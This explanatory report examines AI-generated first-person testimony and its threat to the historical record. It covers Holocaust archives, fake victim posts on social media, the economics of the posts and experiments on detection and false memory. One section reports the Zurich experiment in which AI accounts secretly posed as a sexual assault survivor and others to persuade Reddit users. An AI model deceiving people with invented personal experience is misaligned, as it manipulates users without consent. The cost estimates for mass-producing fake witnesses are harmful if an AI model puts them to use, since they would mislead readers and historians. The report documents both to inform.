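# AI-generated first-person historical testimony and the integrity of the historical record

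## What testimony is and how a language model imitates it

Testimony is an account of events by someone who says they lived through or saw them. It can be a diary, a letter, a memoir, a statement in court or a filmed interview. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now write text in all of these forms. Synthetic testimony is a first-person account of past events that an AI system writes or voices and that no witness gave. Some of it is clearly labeled and does no harm, but some circulates as the memory of a real person alongside witnesses' accounts, and readers and historians then have to tell the two apart. Much of the evidence concerns the Holocaust because Holocaust memorials have documented the problem best, but the same thing can happen to the memory of any war, famine or genocide.

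### Why historians use testimony

Official paperwork records what officials cared about. A deportation list gives names and a date but not what happened inside the wagon. In a genocide the perpetrators also write most of the files, and they destroy some of them. Testimony supplies part of what is missing, and occasionally nearly all of it. Christopher Browning's *Remembering Survival* is a history of Starachowice, a Nazi slave-labour camp for Jews in occupied Poland. According to *From witness to historian*, an essay on the French government's remembrance site Chemins de mémoire, nobody had studied these camps before, and Browning relied almost exclusively on first-hand accounts.

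Historians know that memory is unreliable. The Oral History Association's *Principles and Best Practices for Oral History* (2018), a standard guide for American interviewers, describes recollection as passing through "a changing personal and social context" before it is recorded. Some of the resulting errors are well known. Many survivors of Birkenau recall entering under the words *Arbeit macht frei*, but that gate stands at Auschwitz I, a different part of the camp complex. Many also recall that Josef Mengele himself selected them on arrival, though he could not have been on duty for every arrival. Chemins de mémoire traces such details largely to films like *Schindler's List*. People who were in places no film has shown, and who had never told their story in full, tend to give accounts without these borrowed details, which makes those accounts especially useful to historians.

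A historian can reason about a mistake like the one over the gate because a witness made it. The historian can ask where the witness was in the summer of 1944, when she first told the story, and what she had read or watched by then. An interviewer can question her again, and she may correct herself or admit that she does not know. If two people who never met name the same brutal foreman, their agreement is some evidence, since each had separate access to the facts. All these tests depend on somebody having been there. Without that person, the words may read just as well, but they can only be checked against other sources.

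### How archives came to collect it

Readers already knew eyewitness accounts of war from soldiers' recollections of the Napoleonic Wars and the First World War. In *The era of the witness*, the historian Annette Wieviorka distinguishes three phases of Holocaust testimony. In the first, people who did not survive recorded what was happening to them. The second centres on the Eichmann trial of 1961. In the third, the "era of the witness" proper, survivors' accounts acquired a large role in teaching and politics.

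The best-known collection from the first phase is the underground archive of the Warsaw ghetto. The historian Emanuel Ringelblum started a chronicle on his own in October 1939, and after the Germans sealed the ghetto in November 1940 he built it into a secret organisation with several dozen contributors. They called it Oneg Shabbat, "joy of the Sabbath", after their Saturday meetings. Its members interviewed refugees in overcrowded centres where they risked catching typhus. They worked from prepared surveys and outlines, wrote longer reports from their interview notes and attached detailed descriptions to the documents they gathered, according to the Jewish Historical Institute's *About the Ringelblum Archive*. The accounts often repeat one another, which was useful because the group wanted evidence for trials after the war. It recorded town by town what the Germans did, who gave the orders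 and who helped, according to *The Oneg Shabbat Archive*, by the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum. The members buried the papers in three lots in 1942 and 1943. Searchers recovered the first in September 1946 and the second was found in December 1950, but the third is still missing. Ringelblum and most of his colleagues died before the war ended.

David Boder, a Latvian-born psychologist at the Illinois Institute of Technology in Chicago, took a wire recorder to Europe in July 1946. In about two months he interviewed 130 displaced persons in nine languages, at sixteen sites in France, Switzerland, Italy and Germany, and recorded over ninety hours on two hundred spools. These are the earliest surviving audio recordings of Holocaust survivors. Alan Rosen writes in *Early Postwar Voices* that Boder wanted an authentic record, but was also studying what extreme suffering does to personality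 and hoped the stories would help his interviewees immigrate to America. He would open by telling them, "We know very little in America about the things that happened to you".

There was little demand for Boder's recordings. He published a selection in 1949 as *I Did Not Interview the Dead* and then self-published further volumes of transcripts, which nobody reviewed. By 1999 nobody knew where the original spools were, and the institute's library had to work from copies at the Library of Congress. It did not finish transcribing or translating all the interviews until late 2009, according to Voices of the Holocaust's *The Voices Project*. One spool, of songs that survivors sang in a French refugee camp, sat for fifty years in a mislabelled canister at the University of Akron, according to The Forward's *The First Voices To Emerge from the Holocaust*.

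Boder's experience was typical of the period. According to research summarised in *Digital Dybbuks and Virtual Golems* (Kozlovski and Makhortykh, 2025), post-war courts often sidelined survivors' accounts as less reliable than documents, many historians avoided them for the same reason, and survivors mostly talked among themselves.

The trial of Adolf Eichmann, the SS officer who organised the deportations, changed this. In Jerusalem, the prosecutor, Gideon Hausner, built his case around witnesses. Over a hundred testified, most of them survivors and nearly all speaking for the first time, as the Mémorial de la Shoah's *Eichmann on trial* describes. They answered questions in open court and could be cross-examined, while hidden cameras filmed them. Researchers can still compare their words with other records. One witness, Martin Földi, told the court how he lost his family at a selection.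 Arolsen Archives' *60 years Eichmann trial* places his statement next to his prisoner registration card and research on the family's fate, and Yad Vashem, the Israeli memorial, holds three family photographs that he gave it.

Large video collections followed. In 1978 American television broadcast *Holocaust*, a drama series about an assimilated German Jewish family. Some survivors in New Haven, Connecticut, who came from the Yiddish-speaking world further east, did not recognise their own lives in it. The next year the television journalist Laurel Vlock recorded the testimony of Dori Laub, a psychiatrist and survivor, and a local project grew from that session. It taped nearly 200 people, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Fortunoff Video Archive for Holocaust Testimony*, before giving the tapes to Yale University in 1981. The collection, now called the Fortunoff archive, holds more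 than 4,400 testimonies, which run from half an hour to over forty hours. EHRI's *Fortunoff Video Archive for Holocaust Testimonies*, an entry in a European research catalogue, describes interviews in which the witness leads and the interviewer, who is trained in the history, asks questions mainly to fix a time and place or to hear more about something the witness has mentioned.

Steven Spielberg founded what is now the USC Shoah Foundation in 1994, after making *Schindler's List*. The foundation had collected 52,000 testimonies by 2001 and today holds 60,394, including accounts of the Armenian genocide and other mass atrocities.

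The time for recording new interviews with Holocaust survivors is nearly over. In January 2026 the Claims Conference (2026), which negotiates compensation from Germany for Jewish survivors, estimated that 196,600 were still alive, with a median age of 87. That is about 11 percent fewer than the 220,800 reported a year earlier in its *Holocaust Survivors Worldwide* (2025). It projects that about 66,250 will be alive in 2035, according to JNS's *66250 Holocaust survivors will remain in 2035 Claims Conference predicts*. Ninety-seven percent of living survivors were born between 1928 and 1946, and someone of the median age was six or seven when the war ended. Hardly anyone is left who can describe the ghettos and camps as an adult experienced them, so historians must rely on existing recordings and papers for that knowledge.

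### How a language model writes in the first person

A language model learns from a training corpus, a very large body of text. A program feeds the model a passage, and the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats this process an enormous number of times. The corpus includes memoirs, interview transcripts and court records as well as novels, film scripts and school essays, so the model learns the patterns of all of them.

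To write, the model runs the same calculation forwards. It takes the text so far, computes the probabilities for the next token, and the software draws one, adds it to the end and starts again. The probability of a whole account of *n* tokens is therefore a product:

P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Each factor depends on the words that came before. None of them stands for whether the thing happened.

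Suppose a user asks a chatbot to speak as a girl who lived through the famine of 1932–33 in Soviet Ukraine. The request becomes the beginning of a text, and the model continues it. After the words "I was", an age is likely, and the model happens to select nine. Details that suit a nine-year-old in a Ukrainian village then become more probable, such as a small brother, a grandmother, and men who come to search for grain. The grandmother hides a sack under the stove because grandmothers in accounts of this kind hide food. If the user asks what colour the sack was, the model supplies a colour that fits the story. If the user starts over with the same request, the girl may be seven and the family may own a cow. Developers also give chatbots further training to follow instructions and stay in character, which keeps the persona more consistent over a long conversation, but the persona still has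 no past experiences to recall.

*Shall androids dream of genocides?* (Makhortykh, Zucker and colleagues, 2023) contrasts generative AI with two older kinds of software for exploring testimony, a searchable database that returned fragments of real testimonies and interactive displays that match a visitor's question to an answer a survivor once gave on film. Both retrieve words that somebody said. A generative model produces a new narrative, and its reader usually cannot see which sources shaped it. Many current chatbots combine retrieval and generation by first fetching documents and then writing from them. Facts in the answer may then come straight from a real person's account, but if the chatbot writes in the first person, the "I" still does not refer to a real person.

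A synthetic account can be accurate. Archivists distinguish between whether a record's content is true and whether the record is authentic, meaning that it is what it claims to be. A survivor who misplaces the gate at Birkenau has still given authentic testimony. A synthetic memoir that places the gate correctly is more accurate on that point but still inauthentic. It also adds no evidence. If a model composes ten accounts from patterns it learned from one real diary, the historian still has only one witness, even though the ten accounts look like corroboration.

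The imitation is also likely to be worst for little-documented events, where real testimony is most valuable. A model has thousands of texts about Auschwitz to draw on, many of them repeating the same famous images. It may have only a handful of texts, or none, about a small labour camp or a village massacre, but it will still write fluently, filling the gaps with details from better-known places. Makhortykh and colleagues ask whether scarce training data could distort what AI systems produce about some atrocities. They also describe a borderline case, in which survivors use an AI tool to help tell their own stories. The result can still be testimony if someone records what the software added, because the survivor was there and can answer for the text.

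### Four ways synthetic testimony comes about

Synthetic testimony comes about in four main ways, which differ in who wanted the witness to exist and in what the reader knows.

Language models sometimes invent testimony that nobody asked for. For example, a student asks a chatbot for facts about the 1943 uprising at the Sobibor death camp, and the answer includes two moving sentences in quotation marks, attributed to a named survivor who appears in no archive. Writing about atrocities often quotes survivors, so a quotation was a likely continuation, and the model produced a speaker to go with it.

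A second group exists to make money. AI slop is cheap AI-generated content that people post in bulk, usually for advertising income or payments from a platform. The owner of a social media page might publish the "memories" of a boy who played the violin in a camp, with a generated portrait, and the next day those of a nurse at Stalingrad. The owner may have no view about these events and be interested only in how many people stop to read and share the posts.

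A forger has a purpose and needs readers to believe in one particular document. Someone who wants to deny the Ukrainian famine could have a model write a villager's letter from 1933 describing full barns, copy it out by hand on old paper and claim to have found it in a family attic. People faked memoirs long before AI could write them. Binjamin Wilkomirski, for example, published an account in 1995 of a childhood in Nazi camps that he had invented. AI lets forgers produce fakes easily and in almost unlimited numbers, and those with no gift for writing can use it to write fluently in any voice.

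Role-played testimony is text a model writes when a user asks it to speak as a person from the past. A teacher might have a chatbot answer a class's questions as a stretcher-bearer on the Somme, or a novelist might use one to try out a narrator. Everyone present knows that the stretcher-bearer is made up, and classes have long done similar exercises without computers. But if a pupil posts an answer online without the question, a stranger who finds it has no way of knowing that it came from a lesson, and a forger could have requested the same text.

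## Finding and counting fabricated accounts online

People who have looked for synthetic testimony online have mostly found AI slop on Facebook and TikTok. A typical post combines a generated picture or short video with a third-person caption about a victim. First-person accounts make up a small part of what researchers have documented, and none of the studies and investigations described here counted them separately. The third-person evidence still matters because it costs the same to have a model write in the first person.

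### A hundred Facebook posts

The most detailed count comes from the memorial at the former Neuengamme concentration camp in Hamburg (KZ-Gedenkstätte Neuengamme). In its *AI-Slop schreibt Geschichte* ("AI slop writes history"), dated August 2026, Benjamin Possin analyses 50 images and 50 videos about the camps, all AI-generated and posted on Facebook between 1 June and 7 August 2026. Possin chose Facebook because AI content was easiest to find there, and a new account's feed filled with it after a short search. He searched for "Neuengamme" in German and English, filtered for recent posts, and collected everything available from the period. He then completed the sample with posts that Facebook's algorithm suggested and posts from general searches for concentration camps. He tried to limit the number of posts from the busiest accounts.

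Possin calls his results a snapshot. The percentages describe these hundred posts and not Facebook as a whole, because the sample was not random. The search terms favoured one camp, the algorithm's suggestions depended on what one user had clicked, and Possin held back from collecting many posts from busy accounts, which hides how much a few of them produce. Since he collected only fakes, the percentages also do not show what share of all posts about the camps is fake.

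The posts came from 60 accounts with names like Legends of Time and Backroads of History. One account, Forgotten Chapters, supplied twelve of the posts. All but one of the posts addressed English speakers. The median caption was 104 words long and the longest was 565, so a post often contains a complete short story. Twenty percent of the captions told the story of a particular prisoner without giving a name, and another 16 percent named the prisoner. Possin did not establish whether these people existed. In 24 percent of the posts he saw signs of copying, such as quotation marks around the entire caption, a stray "See less" at the end, or text that broke off mid-sentence. A few captions appeared word for word under different pictures.

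Meta, which owns Facebook, had labelled 34 percent of the posts as AI-generated, but it caught far fewer videos than images:

| | Images | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| Label from the platform | 52% | 16% |
| Watermark of an AI company | 2% | 26% |
| No notice of any kind | 34% | 48% |

The last row makes the platform look better than it should, because Possin also counted prominent user comments that pointed out the fake as notices. Such comments appeared under one in five posts.

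Prisoners help one another in 33 percent of the posts and thank their liberators in 28 percent, while only 11 percent show anyone dead or badly injured. Possin concludes that the posts romanticise the camps more than they play them down. The posts also repeat a few standard elements, with prisoners in striped clothing in 81 percent, barbed wire or fences in 69 percent, and deep mud in 45 percent. Some posts concern little-known subcamps, but only seven of the hundred lack all the standard elements. This fits the expectation that a model will fill gaps in the record of an obscure place with details from famous ones.

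Most posts drew little reaction, with medians of 115 likes, 4 comments and 5.5 shares. The most successful had 2,307 likes, and Possin judged that none had gone viral. He sees the problem in the number of posts rather than the reach of any one. A memorial could rebut a few viral fakes and a platform could take them down, but when sixty accounts post about different invented prisoners, there is no single falsehood to rebut. Someone who searches for a small camp may find mostly fakes, even if each has only a hundred likes. Iris Groschek, a historian at the Hamburg memorials, said that such content was appearing once a minute on some sites, according to Lehn and Yvon's January 2026 report for the news agency AFP, *Clickbait and ‘AI slop’ distort memory of Holocaust*.

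The low numbers may understate the posts' eventual reach. Possin filtered his searches for recent posts, and a post that is a few days old may still gain likes. Other investigators have found individual fakes that spread much further.

### Henek, Hannelore and Peter Kraus

On 4 July 2025 a Facebook post introduced "Henek", a gaunt violinist in the Auschwitz camp orchestra who plays Schubert as other prisoners walk to the gas chambers. In the post, a girl whispers to him, "Your music is the last thing I'll hear." *AI images of Holocaust violin players circulate online*, an AFP fact check by Keating and Gkogkou, reports that the post drew more than 12,000 likes and 5,000 shares, and that versions appeared in Greek, French and Bulgarian. Keating and Gkogkou searched the Arolsen Archives' database of victims and survivors and found nobody who matched. Other posts told similar stories about "Eliska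 Varga", "Jakob" and several men named "Eli Weiss".

The Auschwitz museum pointed out that the men's orchestra played in the men's camp, where a girl was unlikely to pass, and that it mainly played as work columns marched out and back. But museum historian Jacek Lachendro told AFP that some accounts mention the orchestra playing while new arrivals walked to the gas chambers, though not as a rule. The story of Henek thus exaggerates something witnesses reported, which makes it harder to dismiss than a pure invention.

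The case of "Hannelore Kaufmann" is similar. A widely shared post shows a curly-haired girl on a tricycle and describes her as a 13-year-old from Berlin who died in Auschwitz. Lehn and Yvon write that there is no record that she existed. The invented girl does, however, have the name of a real murdered child. According to an earlier report from the same agency, AFP's *‘Incredibly offensive’: Holocaust AI fakes spark alarm* (2025), Yad Vashem has a record of a girl called Hanni Lore or Hannelore Kaufmann, who lived in western Germany and died at Sobibor.

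Attaching invented details to real victims' names appears to be a common method. For *Holocaust for Sale* (2025), the fact-checking outlet Provereno examined nearly a dozen Facebook pages and found that the names often came from Yad Vashem's open database, while the dates, places and circumstances of death were made up. Several pictures, for example, supposedly showed a Bluma Kestenberg born in Kraków in 1928, but the database lists two women of nearly that name, born in 1889 and 1909 in other towns. The captions also included details that nobody could check, such as a boy who played chess with his grandfather.

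One of the pages, "90's History", took its material from the Auschwitz Memorial's posts. *Disgust at fake AI Holocaust victim images on social media*, in Jewish News, describes how the page reworded the biographies and replaced the archival photographs with generated portraits. It replaced the grainy photograph of Helena Waterman-de Jong, a Dutch woman deported in 1942, with a smooth new face. It placed Léon Gorfinkel, a French boy murdered in Auschwitz, in a birthday scene with a cake. Until March 2024 the page had been the official profile of the Tennessee State Fire Marshal's Office. The American company that supposedly managed it, Star Groups LLC, does not appear in the US business registry, according to Provereno.

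Most of these victims cannot object to the posts, but Peter Kraus, a retired obstetrician in Queensland who escaped the death camps as a child, did. Summers (2026), in *Australian Holocaust survivors turned into AI clickbait*, showed him a Facebook post with a "vintage" photograph of him at eight and a short life story in which he was born in Czechoslovakia in 1936 and deported to Auschwitz. Kraus replied that the boy was not him and lacked his glasses, that the country and year of birth were wrong, and that he never went to Auschwitz. His family was on a train there, but a bombed bridge forced the train to change course. "It is made up, but not totally," he said. Relatives of Olga Horak and Eddie Jaku, two other Australian survivors, also rejected the pictures of them. Kraus and Jaku had both published memoirs in 2020, so readers could check the posts against the men's own accounts, which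 they cannot do for a victim who left only a name in a database.

### Accounts that say "I"

All of these posts describe a victim in the third person. Possin did not code whether captions used the first or third person. The closest figure he gives is for speech by prisoners, which occurs in ten of the videos (20 percent). Most of it is dialogue within a scene, such as prisoners encouraging one another, and most of the clips last 8 to 16 seconds. Overall, 62 percent of the videos contain speech, including 22 percent with an English-speaking, documentary-style narrator. Perpetrators speak in more of the videos than prisoners do, but the report gives their share both as 36 percent and as one in four. Its breakdown by language (16 percent in German, 10 percent in English) fits the lower figure better.

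*Der Holocaust als Meme*, a report by the Bildungsstätte Anne Frank, an educational centre in Frankfurt, describes clearer examples from TikTok, where some accounts produce series of artificial witnesses. In one video, which had 12,000 views, a black-and-white Anne Frank introduces herself in an adult's voice and narrates her arrest as it happens, including how she pushes her diary under the mattress. Another account, devoted entirely to making historical and political figures talk, had two Anne Frank videos, one of them with about 580,000 views. In one of the two, she says that she and her family were murdered in Auschwitz and that her father published the diary after the war, although the real Anne Frank died in Bergen-Belsen. Both monologues end with a request to subscribe.

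Other accounts do the same with perpetrators. An animated Josef Mengele, in modern surgical clothing, calls himself a monster in human form. The real Mengele died in 1979 without remorse, so this confession misrepresents what he thought of his crimes.

In January 2025, TikTok users began posting AI-generated "POV" (point of view) videos titled "POV: You wake up in Auschwitz". The videos are first-person only in their camera angle, with the viewer looking down at a prisoner's hands or feet and then around a barrack. Ebbrecht-Hartmann (2026), in *Mit Algorithmen gedenken?*, checked their view counts in November 2025. The most viewed had 108,700 views, and most had between a few hundred and a few thousand. A video criticising the trend, by the history influencer Susanne Siegert, had about 326,000.

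POV clips about other histories drew far more views. The Daily Dot's *Gruesome POV TikToks of horrific tragedies are the latest get-rich-quick AI scheme* found one about waking up enslaved in America in the 1800s with over 2.4 million views and one about the Black Death with 56 million, as well as clips about Hiroshima just before the bomb. Makers' stated aims vary. Hogne, a 27-year-old Norwegian behind one such account, said in the BBC's *'Amateur and dangerous': Historians weigh in on viral AI history videos* that he was teaching people "about cool parts of history". A POV clip imitates what a witness might have seen, but it is testimony only if somebody in it claims to have been there.

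The AI characters with the largest audience who speak as "I" appear in videos about a current war. Tuquero (2026), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found 11 accounts on TikTok, Facebook and YouTube that mainly posted videos of AI-generated American soldiers during the war with Iran. Together the videos had 24.9 million views. In one, a soldier stands in the snow, tells her parents not to worry, and asks whether she has earned a follow yet. One page captions its clips as soldiers' last messages to their families. Although these videos are presented as current messages rather than memories of the past, a copy saved without its label could later be mistaken for a real document of the war.

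*Os vídeos feitos com IA que erotizam a escravidão no Brasil* (Toledo, 2026) identified at least 150 YouTube channels that publish fictional stories of desire and sexual violence from the slavery period to earn advertising money. That figure covers invented stories in general, not only first-person accounts. None of these investigations looked for fake memories of British rule in India or of Partition, or for AI-written memoirs sold as true stories, so they do not show how common those are.

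### What a post earns

Facebook pays some of its users for posts that attract attention. It began paying for certain kinds of video in 2017, extended payment to text and photographs in 2023 with a "Performance Bonus", and merged its schemes into one invitation-only programme, Content Monetization, in October 2024. All the pages that Provereno studied had started or changed their purpose after the 2023 bonus began. Provereno could not confirm that the pages were in the programme, because Meta does not publish a list of participants, but it saw many signs that they were.

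Experts whom Provereno cites put the payment at roughly $0.0065 for each view, like, comment or share. One "90's History" post had about 9,600 likes, 1,270 comments and 970 shares, which at that rate comes to some $77. The medians from Possin's sample give a very different result:

(115 + 4 + 5.5) × $0.0065 ≈ $0.81

This leaves out payment for views, and nobody has shown that these accounts were paid. Still, it explains why a page owner would post constantly. An ordinary post earns less than a dollar, but the pages Provereno examined published 10 to 50 posts a day, which at this rate would bring in about $8 to $40. Provereno reports that most creators earn $10 to $20 a day, which is a modest supplement in a rich country but an attractive income in a poorer one. Occasionally a post like Henek's does far better, and page owners cannot easily predict which posts will.

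In August 2025, the BBC traced many of the Holocaust images to creators in Pakistan who worked closely together. One account had posted screenshots claiming earnings of $20,000 from several schemes, but the BBC could not verify the figure. Another creator, Fazal Rahman, said that a page with 300,000 followers could make $1,000 a month if it reached people in Britain, the United States and Europe, because he reckoned that views from the West were worth eight times as much as views from Asia. This would explain why nearly all of Possin's posts were in English.

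Experts believe that the 2023 bonus also required about 10,000 followers, so an old page with an existing audience is valuable to creators, who hijack, buy or rent such pages. AFP reported that the Two Pennies, a pub in North Shields in northern England, lost its page to a hacker, and that someone in Sri Lanka now runs the page, which has 23,000 followers.

Provereno found no single organisation behind the pages, although their posts were similar. The owners were in Myanmar, India, Nigeria and elsewhere, had started at different times, and seemed to steal successful posts from one another. The Pakistani group the BBC reported on cooperated as people in the same trade do, by sharing Facebook groups and instructional videos. In one video, the creator asks a chatbot for important historical events to post about, and its answers include the Holocaust.

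Some of the money comes from outside the platforms. Several of the POV accounts sold guides to making viral AI videos for between $25 and $37. Some of the soldier accounts directed viewers to outside websites, which could be selling goods or running a scam. Facebook told Tuquero that the pages it removed had not been earning money through its own programme.

### Telling profit from denial

Rahman makes no Holocaust images himself, and when the BBC first asked him about the Holocaust, he did not know what the word meant. Many people in this business probably have no view about the events they fictionalise. AI Forensics, a non-profit research group, told AFP that page owners must keep changing subjects to get an emotional response, and that the Holocaust seemed to be the latest topic.

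Other accounts do promote a view. Bildungsstätte Anne Frank describes a TikTok account devoted to "Anne Clank", a robot Anne Frank who shakes hands with Joe Biden after obtaining trillions of dollars for Israel. Another video puts a version of her into the computer game Fortnite, where German players find her and kill her with "stink bombs". These videos mock Anne Frank and rely on antisemitic stories about money and power. Political groups also use the past without denying it. Wise (2025), in *Fears history is being rewritten with AI technology*, reports that pro-Kremlin activists made AI images of Second World War soldiers alongside Russian forces in Ukraine, to present the invasion as a continuation of that war. These images contain no testimony. In January 2026, German memorials identified both commercial and revisionist motives in an open letter, Arolsen Archives' *Consistent action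 against AI-generated Holocaust distortions on social media platforms*.

The picture alone often does not show why someone posted it. Jens-Christian Wagner, who directs the foundation that runs the Buchenwald memorial, told AFP that images of well-fed prisoners were meant to suggest that the camps were not so bad. But Wise found such an image of Auschwitz on a general "history" page that had also depicted Nancy Green, the Black woman who was the face of Aunt Jemima pancakes, as white. That looks more like carelessness, since an image model trained on many pictures of healthy people may draw healthy prisoners by default. An account's other posts are better evidence of motive. Someone whose page moves from Auschwitz to the Titanic to a Victorian orphan and keeps asking for likes is probably after money. Someone who keeps returning to the same claim about Jews or the death toll probably wants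 to persuade.

However, a page owner who says Peter Kraus was deported to Auschwitz has misrepresented what happened to him, even without intending to distort history. A denier can also reuse a post that someone else made for a few cents. None of these investigations measured what share of the fabricated accounts was made for profit and what share for politics, though the best-documented pages on Facebook look overwhelmingly commercial.

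### The price of 55,000 witnesses

Most of this material so far consists of short captions, but longer accounts would cost little more. Inventing 55,000 testimonies of 2,000 words each, nearly as many as the 60,394 that the USC Shoah Foundation holds, would take 110 million words. English text averages about four tokens for every three words, so a model would need to generate roughly 150 million tokens.

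AI companies charge by the token, and prices vary widely between models. At an assumed $10 per million tokens written, the collection would cost:

150 × $10 = $1,500

That is less than three cents per witness. At $50 per million tokens, the total would be $7,500, or about 14 cents per witness. Short instructions to the model would add little to the cost. Someone with a suitable computer could also run a freely downloadable model and pay mainly for electricity. Provereno describes the cost of producing Facebook posts this way as minimal or close to zero. If a model writes 100 tokens a second and the user runs a hundred copies at once, generating the whole collection would take a little over four hours.

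Real interviews take far longer. The Shoah Foundation needed about five years, from 1994 to 1999, to record roughly its first 52,000. At two hours each, recording 55,000 interviews would take 110,000 hours, or 55 years of full-time work for one interviewer. Somebody also has to find the witnesses, travel to them, operate the camera, and transcribe and catalogue the recordings. Even at an unrealistically low $100 per interview, the collection would cost $5.5 million, more than 3,600 times the cost of the synthetic one.

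The two collections would differ even as text. A two-hour interview may contain 15,000 words, and generating accounts of that length would raise the cost of the synthetic collection to about $11,000. The invented accounts would also repeat details, such as hidden bread or a kind guard, unless someone took the time to vary the instructions. A forger who wanted historians to accept the accounts would have to do that work and much more, but a page owner could skip it because a reader sees only one or two of the posts. If each post earned 81 cents, about 1,850 would cover the cost of writing all 55,000.

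## Judging what fabricated testimony does to readers

Fabricated testimony could damage what people know about the past in three ways. Readers may believe false accounts, start to doubt true ones, or spend their time on fabricated accounts and never get to genuine ones. Researchers have run many experiments on belief and on labels and fewer on doubt, and apparently nobody has directly measured whether fabricated accounts crowd out genuine ones. Most of the experiments used news, political messages or pictures, so they are only indirect evidence of how people respond to an invented witness.

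### Telling a real account from an invented one

People usually do little better than guessing when asked whether a person or a model wrote a short text. Stanford HAI, a university AI institute, describes experiments in which participants judged texts from a dating site, Airbnb and a marketplace for freelancers, and were right 50 to 52 percent of the time. People on such sites write about themselves, as witnesses do, though about much smaller matters. Stories seem no easier to judge. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports on two experiments in which 905 people each read two stories on the same theme, one by a person and one by ChatGPT, and tried to pick the human author. They were right about 40 percent of the time in one experiment and 52 percent in the other.

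In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected judgments from 1,054 people on news texts, some written by six AI models. Participants could not reliably recognise the machine-written texts, even when the model was small enough to run on a good home computer, so a forger would not need an expensive model. Participants who said they knew the field tended to judge more accurately, with a moderate correlation of 0.35.

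Heavy chatbot users may be an exception, since *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) found that they detect AI text accurately. But participants in such experiments know to look for AI text. The University of Michigan describes two experiments with more than 1,300 Americans, most of whom did not consider that a personal message might come from an AI, although some used AI for their own writing. Someone scrolling through Facebook therefore probably notices fewer fakes than the laboratory figures suggest.

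An imitation can seem more genuine than the original. According to 404 Media, Herbold and colleagues had a chatbot imitate specific real people answering questions and showed participants its answers beside the real ones. More than half rated the chatbot more authentic than the person.

Two experiments compared written first-person accounts of the past with deepfakes, which are AI-generated videos. For *Resurrecting Historical Figures*, 813 people either read a life story told by Albert Einstein or Marie Curie or watched a deepfake of the scientist telling it. The readers became more absorbed in the story than the viewers did and found it more credible. In *Deepfaking the Past*, Soto-Sanfiel and Fu (2026) tested 332 Americans on similar material and again a week later. Both times, participants remembered the written accounts better and rated them as more truthful. Soto-Sanfiel and Fu conclude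 that people who enjoy thinking hard are resilient to synthetic realism, which seems hard to reconcile with their finding that such people rated the accounts as truer in both formats. Together, the experiments show that plain text, the cheapest format to produce, is also the more convincing one. They don't show how often it deceives readers, because neither compared a true account with a false one.

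### The Reddit experiment

The best-known test of invented personal experience took place on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People post an opinion there for others to argue against, and award a "delta" to a reply that changes their view. From November 2024 to March 2025, a team at the University of Zurich secretly used AI-run accounts to join these discussions. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's summary of the experiment, explains how the system worked.

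Software selected suitable posts and assigned each at random to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, models received only the post. In the personalised condition, they also received another model's guesses, based on the author's earlier posts, about the author's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics. The third condition used a model with extra training on comments that had won deltas. The system wrote 16 drafts, a model picked the best in a knockout tournament, and an account posted the winner after a delay, usually about 15 minutes. A researcher reviewed every comment for harmful content.

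| Comments | Share that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18% | 13–25% |
| AI, generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI, trained on past winners | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human users | 3% | 2–3% |

The team adds that no user ever raised the concern that an AI had written the comments.

Many of the comments relied on a made-up life. Willison, a software developer, quotes a prompt from the project that forbade the model to lie "about facts and real events" but allowed it to "make up a persona and share details about your past experiences". 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the accounts posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The prompt thus allowed, as a matter of style, false claims of personal experience that a historian would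 call false statements of fact.

The forum's users had not consented, and there was an outcry when they found out. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval of the project but warned the principal investigator. Reddit issued legal demands against the researchers. The team dropped the study after the backlash, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

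As a result, the figures come from a short abstract written while the experiment was still running, and outsiders cannot check them against a full paper. Several choices could have affected the result. The team commented on 1,061 posts but left out 583 that were later deleted. It compared the best of 16 AI drafts with whatever human users happened to write, and did not assign human writers to posts at random. The Decoder gives totals of 1,783 AI comments and 137 deltas, a rate of just under 8 percent, though that count probably includes follow-up replies. Most importantly, no condition prohibited invented experiences, so nobody can tell how many deltas depended on them. The experiment is still good evidence that invented lives can pass unnoticed among people who like to argue.

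### Pictures and false memories

A fake can also change what people remember of something they saw themselves. Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues tested this with 200 Americans in *Synthetic Human Memories* (2024). The team included Elizabeth Loftus, the psychologist known for showing that leading questions distort eyewitness memory. Participants looked through 24 photographs for two minutes, played Pac-Man for another two, and then saw a second set of pictures labelled "AI-enhanced". Depending on their group, these were the same photographs, a set in which AI had altered half of them, or five-second AI videos made from either set. The alterations included adding soldiers to a scene or removing a bride's smile. Participants then answered questions about the original photographs.

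| Second set | False memories out of 12 | Compared with the unaltered photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | 2.3 | – |
| Videos of unaltered photographs | 2.8 | 1.25 times |
| Altered photographs | 3.8 | 1.67 times |
| Videos of altered photographs | 4.6 | 2.05 times |

Based on the published averages and spreads, the altered photographs raised false memories by about 0.8 standard deviations, and the videos made from them by about 1.2. A standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around the average, and both effects are large for psychology. The small rise for videos of unaltered photographs could be due to chance. People who saw videos of altered photographs were also 1.19 times as confident in their false memories as the comparison group.

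All of this happened in one sitting, and participants were remembering pictures they had just seen, whereas a reader of a synthetic memoir has no memory of the camp to distort. The danger is greater for people who do remember, such as survivors and their families. They may absorb details from generated pictures, as some survivors did from *Schindler's List*. An AI interviewer could do similar damage. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had chatbots ask people acting as crime witnesses suggestive questions. The newspaper Toronto Caribbean reports that the generative chatbot caused three times as many false memories as the control condition, and that people were still as confident in them a week later.

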